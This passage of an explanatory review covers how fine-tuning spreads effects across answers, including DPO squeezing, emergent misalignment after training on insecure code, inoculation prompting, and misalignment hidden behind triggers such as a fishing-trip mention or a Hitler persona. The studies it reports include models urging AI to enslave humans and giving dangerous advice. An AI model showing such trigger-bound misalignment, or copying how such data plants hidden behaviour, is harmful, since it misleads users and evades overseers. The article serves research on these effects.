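In the first step, B loses more probability than C, and A gains all the probability they lose. A step against A, the most likely answer, makes both B and C more likely. Ren and Sutherland proved that, in this kind of model, the targeted answer always becomes less likely and the most likely of the other answers always becomes more likely. The remaining answers tend to lose more probability when one answer holds most of it and the targeted answer is unlikely. If all the answers start out equally likely, the untargeted answers gain equally.

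In squeezing, the softmax links the answers by making their probabilities add up to 1. This differs from both spillover and competition in the maze agents, because each answer has its own weights in the last layer and B's probability does not fall as a result of another answer using up B's error.

DPO also pushes the preferred answer up, which can cancel the effect. If B is the preferred answer and both pushes apply at the same point in the text, the scores change by +1 for B, −1 for C and 0 for A, and B rises to 0.486. But two answers share a context only up to the first token where they differ. After that, the upward and downward pushes apply to different contexts and no longer cancel exactly.

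### What happened to the other answers

Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 prompts that each had a preferred and a rejected answer. Every 25 updates, they measured the probability the model assigned to various other answers to 500 of the prompts.

Training only on the preferred answers made those answers steadily more likely. Paraphrases of them, and even the rejected answers, became slightly more likely at first and then less likely. This fits the formula. Training on an answer also raises the probability of similar answers while the error is large, but this spillover shrinks with the error, and the trained answer's rising probability keeps lowering that of the rest. Random strings of words, which have little in common with the trained answer, became less likely from the start.

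Training a model on the answer to one question also made that answer more likely as a reply to a different training question. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this explains some hallucinations, in which a model answers with facts or phrases that it learned for another question. Training on one answer written by ChatGPT also made other ChatGPT answers more likely, even when their content was very different.

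During DPO, every tracked type of answer became less likely, including the preferred answers. The probability moved to the tokens that the model already ranked highest, and their total log-probability rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. These tokens do not necessarily form a good answer, which may be why models sometimes repeat phrases after long DPO training.

If squeezing is worst for unlikely answers, making the rejected answers more likely before DPO should reduce it. Ren and Sutherland did this by first training a model on both the preferred and the rejected answers. With ChatGPT as the judge, this model's answers won 47 per cent of comparisons with an ordinary model's before DPO and 69 per cent after four passes of DPO. With Claude as the judge, the figures were 47 and 60 per cent. Other answers also lost probability more slowly, as the theory predicts.

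Later work has extended the account. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces squeezing to errors that grow quickly along directions where the loss curves sharply, and reduces squeezing with an optimiser that discourages sharp curvature. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* applies the formula to GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to identify harmful tokens before each update.

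### The training method changes the spillover

Fine-tuning can affect tasks that seem unrelated to the training data. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same models on the same data with either supervised fine-tuning, which taught the model to reproduce full worked solutions, or reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for the outcome. The table gives accuracy on one mathematics test and two general knowledge tests.

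| Model | Mathematics (MATH500) | CommonsenseQA | Science questions (SciQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 40.0% | 77.6% | 86.9% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 69.2% | 30.1% | 79.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | 71.4% | 76.1% | 90.7% |

Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both greatly improved mathematics, but supervised fine-tuning damaged common-sense answers much more. Shi and colleagues compared the models' internal features. Supervised fine-tuning quickly added many specialised features, which settled early in training, while reinforcement learning made smaller changes that continued for longer. Disabling a small set of the features that reinforcement learning had strengthened made the model worse at other tasks, so those features contributed to its broader improvement.

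### Insecure code and broad misalignment

The best-known example of narrow training with broad effects comes from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which each answer contained a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new coding tasks.

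The fine-tuned model also gave different answers to questions unrelated to code. These answers sometimes included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology or dangerous advice. On a set of selected questions, 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned in this way, compared with none from the original model. The rate was about 50 per cent for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. The training data contained no such questions, so the changes must have come through shared parameters, which makes this a case of spillover.

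Betley and colleagues tried three controls. Neither training on secure code nor training a model to comply with harmful requests produced similar misalignment. In the third control, the answers contained the same insecure code, but users explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. This also seemed to prevent the broad misalignment, so the researchers proposed that the intention implied by the code matters, not just the code itself.

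A model trained on number sequences with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, also became misaligned, so the effect does not require code. The misalignment was clearest when questions were formatted like the training data. A Qwen model that had only been pretrained also showed the effect, so earlier safety training is not necessary either.

### Does the narrow behaviour come first?

Betley and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct every ten steps as it learned to write either secure or insecure code. Before step 40, the two versions had begun to differ in the code they wrote. Their probabilities of choosing misaligned answers separated only after about step 40 and kept diverging. The narrow behaviour therefore appeared first, but it and the misalignment then continued to develop together, so stopping early would not have cleanly separated them. The two tests use different scales,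 so their results cannot be used to calculate a ratio of learning rates.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to train a model on a narrow task without making it broadly misaligned. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, using several schedules for changing the step size. No schedule gave a clearly better-aligned model at the same or lower training loss. In most of their experiments, misalignment increased as the model learned the training data better.

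Fine-tuning also changed the model's activity on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts in similar directions. The changes were more alike when the model's activity on the two sets of prompts already had more in common before training. One would expect this from spillover through shared parameters, although the study compared activity and not the gradients that make up the tangent kernel.

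Some of the misalignment may come from losing earlier safety training, whatever the new data contain. Zhang and colleagues trained models on answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but the most upvoted ones caused some too.

### A persona, a direction or a distance

One explanation is that a model has learned to imitate many kinds of characters, and training on insecure code strengthens a malicious one. Betley and colleagues cite work by OpenAI researchers, who found a "toxic persona" feature that became stronger in misaligned models. A related explanation is that different harmful datasets push the model's activity in the same direction. Soligo and colleagues found that these directions were very similar across several datasets, and that removing them reduced misalignment.

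Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the effect depends more on the particular training data. They used the original model's activity to measure the distance between each of 822 test prompts and the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data received more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 in the original models.

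These correlations use averages over up to 20 prompts and the layer where the relationship was strongest, so they overstate how well distance predicts the answer to any one prompt. In three of the four datasets, prompts close to the training data also tended to be more open-ended, which may leave more room for a harmful answer. The pattern was not strong for insecure code. Distance did not predict the effect of adding a random token or rewording a question, although a direction fitted to the models' earlier answers did better.

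Their evidence against a single shared direction is more direct. In the Olmo model, the average cosine similarity was 0.77 between the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice, but −0.04 between those for bad medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical direction from the model trained on bad medical advice reduced its misalignment from 4.48 to 1.30 per cent, but removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised it to 15.28 per cent.

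Li and colleagues also instructed models that had not been fine-tuned to act as evil characters. The harmfulness of the models' answers had no consistent relationship with distance, and they consider this evidence against the persona explanation. It is evidence against a persona that fine-tuning activates in every context, but a persona that appears mainly in contexts similar to the training data would also produce the pattern they found.

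The training data's format can matter as much as its content. When Li and colleagues rewrote the medical advice as code, or the insecure code as advice, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5 per cent across the reformatted datasets. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that differences in answer length explained most of why a few good examples seemed to reverse misalignment almost at once. When the researchers matched the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

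### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

In October 2025, Tan and colleagues and, separately, Wichers and colleagues described a countermeasure called inoculation prompting. The developer adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait during training, then leaves it out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues trained a model on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Without that instruction, the model showed no emergent misalignment under the default prompts they tested.

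This resembles blocking, in which a cue that already predicts the outcome leaves little error to drive learning about a new cue. Suppose a model gives an insecure answer a probability of 0.1 without the instruction and 0.9 with it. The instruction then reduces the error on that answer from 0.9 to 0.1, which makes the initial update much smaller. The instruction corresponds to the cue learned earlier, and the model's general tendency to misbehave to the blocked cue.

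The resemblance is only an analogy, because blocking in the one-layer model depends on adding the values of separate cues, and a language model may combine an instruction and a question in other ways. Inoculation could also work by tying the bad behaviour to the instruction, so that the model learns the behaviour fully but shows it only in some contexts.

Tan and colleagues found evidence for this second possibility. The inoculated model had still learned the trait, since it became misaligned again when they told it "You are evil". It also became somewhat misaligned when they told it "You write insecure code", and even when they told it that it wrote secure code.

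### Misalignment behind a trigger

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether several countermeasures remove misalignment or only hide it. They asked models ordinary questions, then repeated the questions with cues from the training data.

Their first countermeasure was to mix harmful examples with harmless ones. They trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which the fish dishes, 20 per cent of the total, contained poison and the rest were safe. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. In another test, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful answers. Even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code, less than 0.4 per cent of GPT-4o's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned.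 Asking for the answer as a piece of Python text raised this to 25 per cent.

Later training on good examples reduced the misalignment but did not remove it. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful answers, 0.41 per cent of its answers to questions in the code format were misaligned, about ten times the rate for questions without that format. The maze agents also kept some of what they learned in their first stage of training, but the language model kept much less.

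Dubiński and colleagues also retested the control in which users had asked for insecure code to teach a class. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time when the questions mentioned preparing class materials, but almost never otherwise. GPT-4o showed almost no such effect. A legitimate request therefore prevents broad misalignment on ordinary questions, as earlier work concluded, but not always on questions that resemble the training data.

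Inoculated models also gave misaligned answers to certain prompts, some of them harmless. One set of GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction gave misaligned answers when told "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", but the original model and models trained on secure code did not.

In the clearest case, researchers trained models on 90 questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the models gave their name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time when a question used the format of those 90 examples. The researchers then inoculated ten models by training them with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the instruction, seven of the ten gave that name at most 1 per cent of the time. With it, the nine models in which inoculation had worked gave the name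 close to 100 per cent of the time. Telling those nine never to adopt unexpected characters also triggered the persona at substantial rates. Spillover here seems to depend more on an instruction's wording than on its meaning, although a differently worded inoculation instruction had far fewer triggers.

One of their experiments comes closer to testing the role of error. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions when instructed to do so. Some copies were trained on answers that GPT-4.1 itself had written under that instruction, so they should have predicted the training data with less error. Others were trained on answers written by Qwen3-32B. When the researchers repeated the instruction in testing, about 12 per cent of answers were misaligned in the first group and 22 per cent in the second. When they used instructions that were merely similar, the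 first group showed no misalignment.

In further tests with DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B, conditional misalignment increased as the training answers became less likely under the model, which is consistent with an explanation based on error. However, training Qwen3-32B on its own answers did not substantially reduce its misalignment, and answers from another model differ in style as well as likelihood.

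### What researchers measured and what they inferred

Researchers have directly measured these behaviours in language models, including the probabilities that DPO changes, the rates of misaligned answers and the cues that trigger those answers. They have also measured overlaps in the models' internal activity. The evidence linking these results to learning rates and kernels is less direct.

Ren and Sutherland could compute the kernel directly only for a small network that classifies handwritten digits. After about 30 passes through the data, the ranking of how strongly digits affected one another stayed fairly stable, even as the kernel changed. The calculation was too large for language models, so they used the observed changes in probability to set a lower limit on the kernel's size. This limit was also fairly stable during fine-tuning, which supports their use of the formula but does not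 show which features two answers share.

Brown and Young estimated a learning rate for each colour and shape and a table of spillover between them, but none of the misalignment studies described here estimates either for behaviours. Their work also provides the clearest evidence that one learned feature can hinder the learning of another across stages of training. They mention emergent misalignment as a reason to study the problem, but they experimented only on maze agents. The idea that blocking explains inoculation in language models is therefore still an inference from smaller systems.

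One test would be to train models on the same insecure code with two equally distinctive instructions, only one of which makes that code more likely. If both instructions reduced misalignment on ordinary questions equally, the models would probably be tying the behaviour to a context. If the instruction that made the code more likely reduced misalignment more, the smaller training error would be a more plausible cause.
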